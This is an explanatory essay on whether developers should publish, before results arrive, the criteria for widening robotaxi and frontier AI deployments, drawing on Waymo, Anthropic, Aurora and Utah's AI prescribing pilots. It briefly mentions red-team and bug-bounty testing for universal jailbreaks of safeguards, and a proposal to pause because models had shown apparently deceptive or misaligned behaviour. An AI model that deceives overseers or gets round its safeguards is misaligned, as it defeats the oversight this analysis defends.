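# Publishing the criteria for expanding an AI deployment in advance, or keeping them internal

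## What expansion criteria are and what a developer can disclose about them

Companies that build robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves) or frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) rarely release a new system everywhere at once. A robotaxi company starts on a few streets with a safety driver, takes the driver out, and then adds neighbourhoods, night hours, rain, airports and freeways. An AI company may give a new model to a few dozen partners for weeks or months before ordinary customers can use it. At each step, somebody has to decide whether the system is ready for more, using a standard that may be a written number or only a shared sense that the evidence looks good enough.

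An expansion criterion is a requirement a developer sets for widening a deployment to more users, places, conditions or powers. Developers, regulators and researchers disagree about who should see these criteria. Some want them public before the evidence comes in. Others would publish the methods but keep the numbers internal, or show the details only to a regulator or an independent reviewer. The disagreement is hard to follow at first, partly because "publish the criteria" can mean half a dozen things.

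### One step on the road and one in software

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began taking public riders onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. This widened its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to drive. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) based the decision on "millions of miles" of freeway driving with employees and guests, along with testing and operational preparation. Executives said that trial lasted more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). Waymo's announcement did not give a numerical threshold for the trial.

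Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. It stopped them again in November, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the ban will stay until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV's condition is an expansion criterion set by a regulator, and it doesn't include a public number either.

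The AI company Anthropic took a comparable step in June 2026. In April it had given Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations that defend or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs had to improve before ordinary customers could use models of this class. In late May, 9to5Mac (2026) reported that the company was promising such models to all customers "soon". On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built the "highly robust safeguards" needed for general access. A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the safeguards "robust enough for a general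 release". Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or the earlier post may have been cautious. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements, because none of them specifies what level of protection counts as "robust".

Safety engineers have terms for what is missing in both cases. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, takes two definitions from an international standard. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is the value that a developer uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For example, "freeway crashes are acceptably rare" is a criterion, and "fewer than one injury crash per million miles" is its target. Waymo uses "target" for what most writing on AI calls a "threshold", the number or level that a measurement must reach.

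### A worked example

Suppose a robotaxi firm will add freeways after 3 million test miles with no injury crash. If injury crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* = −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the fleet passes the test, the 95% upper bound on its injury crash rate is about 1 per million miles, meaning that a fleet with a higher true rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

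The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. A fleet that averages an injury crash every 2 million miles is twice as safe as the bound but passes only about 22% of the time, and one that averages a crash every 10 million miles passes about 74% of the time. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, and the same crash-free run supports a bound of only about 1.5 per million miles. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) repeats a calculation that an automated car would need to drive about 725,000 miles without a crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than a human driver, and about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show the same for fatal crashes. Rarer harms take longer to test for, which is one reason a firm might count injuries or near misses instead of deaths.

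The firm can disclose six things about its freeway step: the measure, the threshold, the counting rules, the results, the decision with its reasons, and the planned date and place.

If a firm discloses only its measure, such as injury crashes in freeway testing, outsiders can already see what it leaves out. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). A count of injury crashes would have stayed at zero throughout. A highway engineer who knew the measure could have raised that objection in advance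 without seeing any figures.

An outsider who knows the threshold, zero in 3 million miles, can do the arithmetic above and argue about whether it is strict enough. They can also see when a published number is not the one that matters. For example, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations that the state adopted in April 2026, requires a company that wants to change the operating terms of an existing permit for ordinary light vehicles to drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended operational design domain. (A first permit requires 50,000.) By the rule of three, even 25,000 miles without a crash leave the upper bound at 120 crashes per million miles. The mileage can therefore only set a minimum of experience, and the decision must depend mostly on the updated safety case that the company also submits, which is a structured argument, backed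 by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The DMV uses its judgement to assess the safety case, and the law firm Covington points out in *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) that the rules leave "unreasonable risk" undefined.

Counting rules can completely change the meaning of a threshold. They determine which data count, over what period, and whether the firm may repeat a failed test. A fleet with a true rate of one injury crash per million miles has about a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without one. If the firm may restart the count after each crash, the same fleet is certain to pass eventually, after about 19 million miles on average. The definition of a crash matters as much. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) discusses a study of human ride-hail drivers that found one crash per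 15,414 miles when it counted every crash, and one per 85,027 when it counted only those with a meaningful risk of injury, which it took to mean any impact at 5 miles per hour or more. The choice of definition therefore changes the human benchmark more than fivefold. Older miles may also be a poor guide to the current system. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its record. Three million miles spread over six software releases are weaker evidence about the sixth release than the same number driven on that release alone.

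Suppose next that the firm releases its results, which show no injury crashes in 3.2 million miles. An outsider can now form a view of how safe the fleet is, but cannot tell whether the firm kept to its own standard without knowing the threshold and the counting rules. Waymo publishes many results of this kind, including a report of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. This is substantial evidence about the service as a whole, but it does not show what the company required of its cars before it let them onto freeways.

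Publishing the decision with its reasons shows whether the criterion affected it. Suppose the test produced one minor injury, when another driver ran into the back of a stationary test car, and the firm expanded anyway. That may well be sensible, but an outsider who sees only the launch cannot tell whether the test met the criterion or the firm waived it.

The planned date and place give city officials time to prepare, residents time to object, and competitors advance notice, but by themselves they are not evidence of safety. Combined with the threshold, they can also show that a schedule is too short for the test. For example, a firm that drives 50,000 freeway test miles a week needs 60 weeks to reach 3 million, so a launch date six months away would be questionable. Companies tend to withhold this information. Waymo declined to say when freeway rides would reach its other markets, according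 to Claims Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025), and Anthropic had no clear timeline for offering the less restricted Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Who sees what, and when

The company can disclose each of the six items to three audiences: its own staff and board, a regulator or independent reviewer, and the public. It can inform each audience before or after it decides to expand. The table shows one policy that the freeway firm might choose.

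| Item | Staff and board | Regulator or reviewer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure: injury crashes in freeway testing | Before | Before | Before |
| Threshold: none in 3 million miles | Before | Before | After |
| Counting rules: which miles, which injuries, any restarts | Before | Before | Never |
| Results | Before | Before | After |
| Decision with reasons | Before, as a draft | Before, as a draft | After |
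| Planned date and place | Before | Before | After |

This firm's approach doesn't fit either label, publishing the criteria or keeping them internal. The table has eighteen cells, and a firm could defend filling them in quite different ways. Under California's permit process, the safety case goes to the DMV, which may consult outside experts under confidentiality terms. Waymo has published twelve criteria for approving a release but not their targets, as Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

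Timing matters most for the threshold. In the table, the public learns of the 3-million-mile threshold only after the launch, together with the result of 3.2 million clean miles, so outsiders can't rule out that the firm chose a threshold just below its mileage. Disclosure before the decision may also come too late, for example if the firm has already driven 2.9 million clean miles when it announces the threshold. Advance publication in the strict sense therefore means that the developer publishes the criterion before the evidence that will count towards it is available.

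Anthropic published results and reasons on the day of its June launch. It reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Readers can weigh these findings, but they cannot work out whether Anthropic would have stopped the launch if the institute had found a complete jailbreak, or whether 1,000 hours was the planned amount of testing or simply the time available.

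### Safeguard thresholds in frontier AI

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that resemble expansion criteria. These frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, are public policies on severe risks. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers usually write these as if-then commitments. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have the specified safeguards in place or will delay the work.

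A capability threshold is a level of danger at which a developer takes on a new duty, whereas an expansion criterion is a test of readiness that a developer must meet before it may expand a deployment. A rule that any car able to exceed 50 miles per hour must have stronger brakes is like a capability threshold, while the freeway firm's rule about 3 million miles is an expansion criterion. Raising the required mileage makes the firm's rule stricter, but raising a capability threshold makes a safety framework less strict.

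Safety frameworks and expansion criteria overlap. When a framework forbids release until certain safeguards exist, those safeguards are a necessary condition for wider access. But frameworks seldom specify what would be sufficient, including which users would get access next, how long a model's defences must withstand attack, and what problems among early partners would delay expansion. For example, in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report on the model's abilities and tests, Anthropic explains that it withheld the model from general release because of a large increase in capabilities. It gave only a verbal description of the path to general release. The record of how developers have written, revised and followed their safety frameworks is therefore closely related but imperfect evidence about expansion criteria. It shows more about how companies treat public promises than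 about how they decide to widen access.

People who favour publication expect three benefits. First, outsiders can hold the developer to the criteria it has published, and a board that wants to expand without meeting them has to explain why. Second, publication should expose quiet revisions, which are changes to a published criterion that the developer neither announces nor explains, because anyone who kept the old text can compare it with the new. Third, publication may build norms among developers, if rivals adopt a published criterion or have to say why theirs is weaker.

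Critics expect publishing a criterion to cause three problems. The firm may meet the criterion without achieving the safety it stands for, such as by collecting its 3 million miles on empty freeways at dawn. Competitors may infer the firm's product plans from the threshold and the mileage so far. And if the firm discovers halfway through that 3 million miles is too few, it may be reluctant to raise a public threshold, because doing so delays the launch and looks like an admission that the old threshold was unsafe.

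## The case for publishing criteria before the results are in

Supporters of advance publication worry that a company may loosen its criteria as results come in. If another driver injures a passenger in one of the freeway firm's cars just short of 3 million miles, managers who want to launch can argue that the crash shouldn't count. Even they may not know whether they would have accepted that argument before the crash.

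Choosing the criterion after seeing the results also makes a firm more likely to pass a fleet that isn't ready. Suppose the firm tracks five independent measures, and an unready fleet has a 5% chance of passing a test on any one of them. The chance of wrongly passing that fleet is 5% if the firm names its measure in advance, but 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, if it waits and picks whichever measure looks best. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would fall between the two. Writing the criterion down early removes the choice, and publishing it lets everyone else check that the firm set it in advance.

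### If-then commitments

In frontier AI, the argument took shape in 2023, when METR made a public case for safety frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, its name for these frameworks. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. "Scaling" here means making models more capable.

METR wanted adoption of a policy to be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it. That requires some way to check, so METR asked for key stakeholders to be able to verify that the developer was carrying out the policy, for third parties to have the chance to criticise it, and for changes not to happen "in a rushed or opaque way". A month later, METR followed its own advice on a small scale when some readers worried that its post presented these policies as a good substitute for regulation. It edited the post, marked the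 changed paragraph and linked to the original.

Anthropic had published the first such policy a week before METR's post. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes perhaps its most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling or delay deploying new models whenever the company's ability to scale outpaces its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through one if-then commitment in detail. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea and later came to doubt parts of it. The commitment's capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. According to the notes, this person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and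 with the model's help would have, for instance, a better than 10% chance of success. A developer whose model crosses the tripwire may deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

Criteria published in advance can win support from people who disagree about the danger. Someone who thinks no model will reach the tripwire for decades gives up little beyond the cost of testing, while someone who expects it next year gets protections that take effect if that happens. Agreement is much harder to reach once a model has crossed the tripwire, because both sides then know who will bear the burden.

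A later post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposes that developers act as though they had written if-then commitments in about 2020, and pause now because models have since shown what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone whose standards have drifted. But nobody can establish what a developer would have signed in 2020, so a developer that doesn't want to pause can always say it would have chosen different conditions. A public document from that time would have settled at least that part of the argument.

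Supporters also expect a public commitment to change what staff do. METR wrote that a developer has to move from broad principles to specific positions on which abilities it couldn't handle, which tests matter most and which protections to improve first. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky adds that a company can work backwards from the commitment. If it expects a model to reach the tripwire in two years, it knows how long it has to build the safeguards and can hire accordingly. He cites Anthropic's statement that teams including security, red-teaming and interpretability "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the company's next safety standard in time.

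That account comes from the company itself, and an internal target with a budget attached might have led to the same hiring. But if the target is public, customers, journalists and rivals can see the company miss it. A security manager asking for more staff can then point to a promise that the chief executive would be embarrassed to break.

Other benefits depend on outsiders seeing the text. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a supporter's post from the same period, mentions that commitments help outsiders predict what AI companies will do and help the companies coordinate with one another. Karnofsky hopes for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on protections because they can't release powerful models without them. By the time he wrote, sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to produce similar policies.

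The claim that a developer can't fit a published criterion to the evidence is weakest when the developer can replace the test. Developers often begin with a simple test, such as a set of biology questions, that is easier than the dangerous task itself. If a model does well on it, the sensible next step is often to pause and build a better test, because the first may have raised a false alarm. METR (2024) acknowledged that this may undermine the accountability that clear commitments are meant to create. A developer under commercial pressure would be designing the second test after seeing the result of the first, and could easily shape it to get the answer it wanted. METR called for accountable and transparent processes for updating tests and thresholds. The firm in the freeway example would have to publish in advance both the 3 million miles and what it will do if the test fails and somebody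 proposes a different one.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and Karnofsky wrote that they should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Both saw the published policies partly as practice for regulation. Developers would try out tests in public, critics would find their faults, and governments could later require the versions that worked. On this view, a published criterion can be useful even if the developer that wrote it later breaks it, as long as others have learned from it how to write a better one.

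### The escape clauses

METR and Karnofsky also both allowed developers an exception. Under METR's version, a developer may keep scaling past its own limits if it believes that the risk from other developers' scaling is unacceptably high and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then say openly that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Karnofsky's short version is looser, letting a developer stop adhering to its commitments if somebody who doesn't adhere to them is close to building more capable models. He refers readers to METR's more detailed wording, under which the developer would also seek the US government's input on its choices.

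The exit exists because incautious developers take the lead if only cautious ones stop, and METR thought that this could leave the world at greater risk than having no policies at all. But the exit also makes it harder for outsiders to compare promise with conduct, because they mostly lack the information needed to judge whether a rival is "close". METR's wording requires a developer that uses the exit to tell its employees, its board and state authorities, but not the public. A developer could therefore publish its criterion, invoke the exit in a confidential letter to officials and still comply with that wording. Someone who supports publication for the sake of outside scrutiny should want the notice to be public too.

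The same argument for an exit is harder to make for vehicles. An AI developer can at least claim that the world is safer if it reaches a dangerous capability before a careless rival does, but a robotaxi firm that hasn't finished its freeway testing can't claim that a rival's reckless launch makes its own cars safer to ride in. The firm may face the same commercial pressure, but it has no safety reason to allow for it in its criteria.

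### Aurora's driverless trucks

The policies that METR and Karnofsky described mostly concern when to stop. Aurora, which makes self-driving systems for freight trucks, applied a similar idea to when to go ahead. It pledged in *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* that "We will not launch driverless operations until our safety case is closed." It had planned to start carrying freight between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2024 with nobody on board.

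Driving trucks between two terminals is easier than running taxis in some respects, since Aurora chose the route and carried no passengers. But Aurora faced the same decision as a robotaxi company that takes out the safety driver, and it used the same tools, an operational design domain and a safety case. The example is more useful because it took place in Texas, where state and federal law already allowed driverless trucks. The launch did not depend on a permit process like California's, so Aurora both set the criterion and decided whether it had met it.

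The company also published a running score, the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) describes as a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims in the safety case. In its simplest form, such a measure is the total weight of the closed claims divided by the total weight of all claims. The score was 97% at the end of October 2024 and 99% at the end of January 2025. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that it reached 100% in April, when the company closed the remaining software and vehicle claims, and that regular driverless operations began on 27 April. Aurora said it was the only company in the industry to quantify its progress this way.

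Aurora's launch was about four months late. Chief executive Chris Urmson told investors on the third-quarter earnings call that the remaining obstacles were mainly "some elements of surface street driving" and some kinds of freeway construction (ABC News, *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April*, 2024). Aurora moved the date and kept the stated criterion, which is how supporters say a public criterion should work. Investors could see that the safety case was unfinished, and launching at 97% would have contradicted what the company had said.

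The delay is only moderate evidence that the promise had any effect. A company that wasn't confident about construction zones might have waited anyway. Waiting was also cheap, because Urmson said that the new timeline would have a "negligible financial impact", and Aurora had added nearly $500 million to its balance sheet that August. A harder test would be a company that was running out of money at 97%. (Aurora later put an observer back in the driver's seat, which bears more on what happens to a criterion after the launch.)

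Outsiders also knew much less about the criterion than the score suggests. For each claim, an Aurora team wrote a "definition of done" that specified the evidence needed to satisfy it. Aurora says that its teams did this early and that staff called Safety Case Leads then judged the evidence, with considerable freedom to ask for more. This procedure is sensible and fixes the standard before the results arrive, but Aurora kept the definitions internal. If a team had relaxed one in March 2025 to meet the April date, the public criterion would still have been "all claims closed", and nobody outside the company could have seen the change.

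Aurora did not give the weights either, and without them a reader can't interpret the percentage. Suppose the safety case had 100 claims. A score of 97% could mean that 3 claims of average weight were open, that 30 claims with a tenth of the average weight were open, or that a single heavily weighted claim was open, such as one about construction zones. The score did not mean that the trucks were 97% safe, since a single open claim could be the one that matters. Aurora took between five and six months to gain the last three percentage points.

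Even a score of 100% left room for judgement. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a release process in which a requirement that fails its test goes to the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, as a risk. The board may see the risk resolved or mitigated, or may finally accept it. Most safety organisations need some procedure like this, because a rule that no test may ever fail encourages people to write easy tests. But "closed" can then include risks that Aurora's executives knew about and accepted, and the public doesn't know how many there were. The report also describes an acceptable level of performance that Aurora would set before any driverless launch, but doesn't give the number. Aurora simulated fatal truck collisions that happened on the route from 2018 to 2022 and found that its system would have prevented all 29 in which it could have been driving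 the vehicle that started the crash. It reported this result without a pass mark, so readers can't tell whether preventing 27 would have been enough.

Aurora therefore published its measure, its threshold, and its planned date and place, but kept most of its counting rules internal. It also briefed federal and state officials confidentially on its plans. From what Aurora published, outsiders could tell whether it had broken its promise by launching with the safety case still open, but not whether it had weakened the safety case.

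A second number from Aurora shows how much the counting rules can matter. The company estimated that about 90% of loads would need no on-site support by launch. This was a measure of the product, never a safety condition. On-site help is expensive, and a flat tyre counts against the score even if the truck handles it perfectly. Remote help doesn't count, nor does on-site help that Aurora later judges unnecessary in its own analysis.

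In the last quarter of 2024 the figure was 79%, or 88% without the first two weeks, when Aurora said a software fault had lowered it. In the first quarter of 2025, 95% of loads on the software release meant for the launch needed no on-site support, compared with 88% of loads across all releases. Aurora said the 95% exceeded its estimate of 90%. The comparison is fair, because customers would be getting the launch release. But Aurora had not specified in advance which releases would count, and across all releases it fell two points short. Readers can question the comparison only because Aurora published the estimate beforehand and both results afterwards. If 90% had been a safety threshold, whether the trucks could launch would have depended on which releases Aurora chose to count.

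### AI prescribing in Utah

A government agreement can require the developer to get a second party's consent before changing the terms, which Aurora's pledge did not. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla explained the process in a blog post when it announced the pilot, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), so the public could read about it before there were any results.

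The contract is also public. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months from the day the system becomes available to customers. It binds Nolla to a safety protocol in an attached schedule, and all parties must sign any amendment to the protocol. Nolla therefore can't loosen the stages on its own partway through, as a company with a voluntary policy could. The state could still agree to loosen them, and a signed amendment helps outsiders only if someone publishes it.

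As Bruce reports them, the three stages are defined by volume. A patient can learn from them how closely a doctor is watching, but not how many bad prescriptions would keep the system in its first stage. Any error thresholds for Nolla would belong in the attached protocol. Utah has published such thresholds for a separate pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews before they go to the pharmacy, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

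Anyone can use those figures to work out how strict the test is. The first stage allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests, and the second at most 9 in 1,000. A system that disagrees with doctors 2% of the time has about a 44% chance of passing the first stage, so that stage is a weak filter. Its chance of passing the second is only about 0.5%. But doctors review the 1,000 requests in the second stage after the fact, so most of the protection against a mediocre system comes when patients may already have their medicine. A critic could use this calculation to ask for a longer first stage before the first patient signed up.

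Publishing the thresholds also lets readers see gaps in them. The state's summary doesn't explain what happens if Legion records a fifth disagreement at request 180, or whether the company may fix the software and start again. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a doctor who reads the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, and a dangerous renewal counts the same as a trivial difference of opinion.

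Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, shows that experts object to published terms, and that the timing of their objections affects how useful they are. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the same volumes as Legion's, with 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 reviewed afterwards. The state entered into the agreement on 6 January 2026. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter of concern, signed by 11 of its 14 members, complaining that it had learned of the agreement late. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board had objected more than three months after the state agreed to the terms, when changing them would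 have meant reopening a signed contract.

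## The case for publishing methods but keeping thresholds internal

Utah could reduce Legion's test to one percentage because a doctor checks each renewal and either agrees or disagrees. Driving has no equivalent check. A robotaxi can avoid every crash and still block an ambulance, or obey every traffic rule and still react badly when another driver runs a red light. Waymo judges each new release on twelve criteria together. It has published the criteria and described who applies them, but not published the targets.

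### What Waymo measures

Six of the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues list concern how the car drives. They cover predicted collision risk, collision avoidance, situations with a high potential for injury, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, compliance with traffic rules, and "impeded progress", meaning stops and slowdowns that delay or endanger others. The other six mostly concern whether Waymo has done its safety work properly. They are system safety analysis, cybersecurity, checking that requirements are met, investigating bugs according to their worst plausible outcome, risk management, and monitoring cars already in service. A release could drive well in every test and still fall short on these, for example if engineers hadn't finished analysing what happens when a component fails.

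Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to what most passengers would ask about. Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new release will have at each level of severity, and compares that with the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. Much of the estimate comes from simulation because new software has driven few miles. When a safety driver takes over during a test, engineers simulate what the car would have done next and how other road users would have reacted, as Webb, Smith and colleagues explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

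Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo predicts 0.8 for its new release. That is well below the human rate, but it is worse than the previous release if that one had a rate of 0.5. The new release might also be better overall but worse at turning across oncoming traffic. Waymo's reviewers therefore also compare each release with earlier ones, look at specific types of interaction, and consider how much they trust the estimate.

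Collision avoidance testing covers dangerous situations that somebody else starts. Waymo compares the release with a benchmark, such as its model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard, a standard real drivers don't always meet. In each scenario the car does better than the benchmark, worse, or the same, depending on whether it crashes and how badly people are likely to be hurt. Waymo grades the scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score. If the car beat the model in 30 of 200 scenarios, lost in 10 and tied in the rest, the overall result would favour the car, but a reader who didn't know the minimum score couldn't tell whether ten losses were acceptable.

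Risk management deals with gaps between what the car should do and what engineers expect it to do. Staff rate each gap by its likelihood and severity. Any risk that stays above "very low" after they try to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which reviewers must approve and engineers must resolve within a set time. A release can apparently meet this criterion with known risks unresolved, if reviewers have approved them and the work to resolve them is on schedule. Aurora's Safety Review Board had a similar power to accept risks.

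### How Waymo decides

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. Each method has a formal owner, an expert who recommends targets for it. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the recommendations into guidance for each planned release, and the Safety Board approves or modifies that guidance. After testing, the owners report on how the release performed, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the board decides.

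Certified safety experts lead the team that writes the company's safety case. They did not develop or carry out the methods, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias.

Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board sets which driving conditions it may handle, how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide those miles between cities, and how quickly the release reaches the whole fleet. The mileage limit matters because the expected number of injury crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. At 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 1 million miles a month would average 0.8 crashes a month, and one that drives 5 million would average 4. If the board doubts the estimate, it can start with the smaller fleet and check the prediction. It can also allow fewer miles in a city where, for example, heavier rain makes the estimate less certain.

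None of the twelve criteria formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom shows that a release is unreasonably risky. The board uses judgement to combine the results, because nobody can yet add up risks from so many sources into one figure. Still, single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones.

### Why targets might stay inside the company

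The best argument for this approach is that most of the discipline comes from setting targets early, which a company can do in private. Choosing the measure beforehand stops the company from picking whichever looks best afterwards, even if nobody outside knows which one it chose. A manager who wants to relax the collision target in June has to persuade the owner who recommended it in March, the committee that reviewed it and the board that approved it.

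The decision to expand also depends on many signals, so a single public number would misdescribe it, and a rigid rule covering all of the signals would work badly. Suppose a safe release has a 95% chance of meeting each of twelve independent targets. It would meet all twelve only about 54% of the time (0.95^12), so requiring it to meet every target would hold back nearly half of all safe releases. The company could avoid this by loosening every target, but that would weaken the tests. A board that can investigate a narrow miss and decide whether it matters may do better.

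Webb, Smith and colleagues point out that targets also vary with place, use and vehicle. If Waymo published its targets, it would need a long table and would have to revise it often. Outsiders might then think Waymo was quietly loosening its standard when it was making a sensible adjustment, such as accepting a higher crash rate in a city where human drivers also crash more.

These are good reasons not to base the decision on one public number, but weaker reasons for withholding the targets. Waymo could publish all twelve sets, state that the board may approve a release that misses some of them, and explain each miss afterwards. It could also publish a more lenient rule. If the rule allowed one miss, a safe release in the example above would pass about 88% of the time.

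The internal discipline has limits too. The owner who recommends a target also reports on whether the release met it, and the same board approves both the targets and the release. In 2020 that board included executives from the product team as well as from safety and engineering. These people may well be careful, but they all work for a company that wants to expand. (Developers can game internal criteria as well as public ones.)

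Waymo gives a different reason for leaving the targets out of the 2025 paper. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and that they must first discuss more precisely which metrics can capture the remaining risk. They present the criteria as a first step towards a standard, and refer readers to other Waymo papers on how it sets some of its targets. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the blog post that announced the paper, likewise explains that the industry has no consensus on how to establish readiness and that Waymo hopes to guide one. Nothing in this reasoning depends on secrecy. (Waymo did once sue to keep parts of a California permit application confidential, but that is a separate matter.)

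The need for agreement is a good reason not to propose a number for the whole industry, since companies' counting rules differ. But Waymo doesn't need anyone's agreement to publish the targets it already uses, with its own definitions. Aurora published a score that no other company used, and critics could still ask what it meant. Published targets might speed up the discussion Waymo wants, because regulators would have figures to compare.

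### Met, missed or moved

The main objection is that an outsider who sees only the methods and the launch cannot tell whether the company met its target, missed it and went ahead, or changed it. Waymo's process allows all three. The board can approve a release after weighing a missed target against other evidence, and it can modify proposed targets before a cycle begins. Webb, Smith and colleagues write that Waymo continuously refines its performance targets as its deployments grow and it collects more data. A competent company should do this, but the public cannot see whether a target has been loosened or tightened.

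As a partial remedy, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of its targets before testing and reveal the targets themselves after the decision. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different code. Anthropic used hashes in April 2026 for software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so that it could release the details after the software's owners had fixed them. A company would have to add random text to a short target before hashing it, or somebody could discover the target by hashing every plausible number until one matched. Outsiders could later check that the target hadn't changed during the test, but a highway engineer still couldn't object to a weak target before the launch. The method also depends on the company revealing the file even when the result is embarrassing.

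Waymo's freeway recall shows how much the public can learn under the present arrangement. Waymo filed the recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, on 17 June 2026 and updated it on 2 July. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway operation, because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

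According to the filings, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had added measures such as better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had identified the root causes and "appropriately addressed" them. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway operations on 25 June, about a month before public riders started to return.

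Outsiders can check that Waymo's internal bodies acted quickly after the May events and took cars off freeways without a public threshold requiring it, which counts in favour of Waymo's approach. They can also check that the April measures did not prevent another problem with construction zones, although the cars in May made a different mistake in a different region. But much of this information is public because federal rules require recall filings, which companies make after something has gone wrong.

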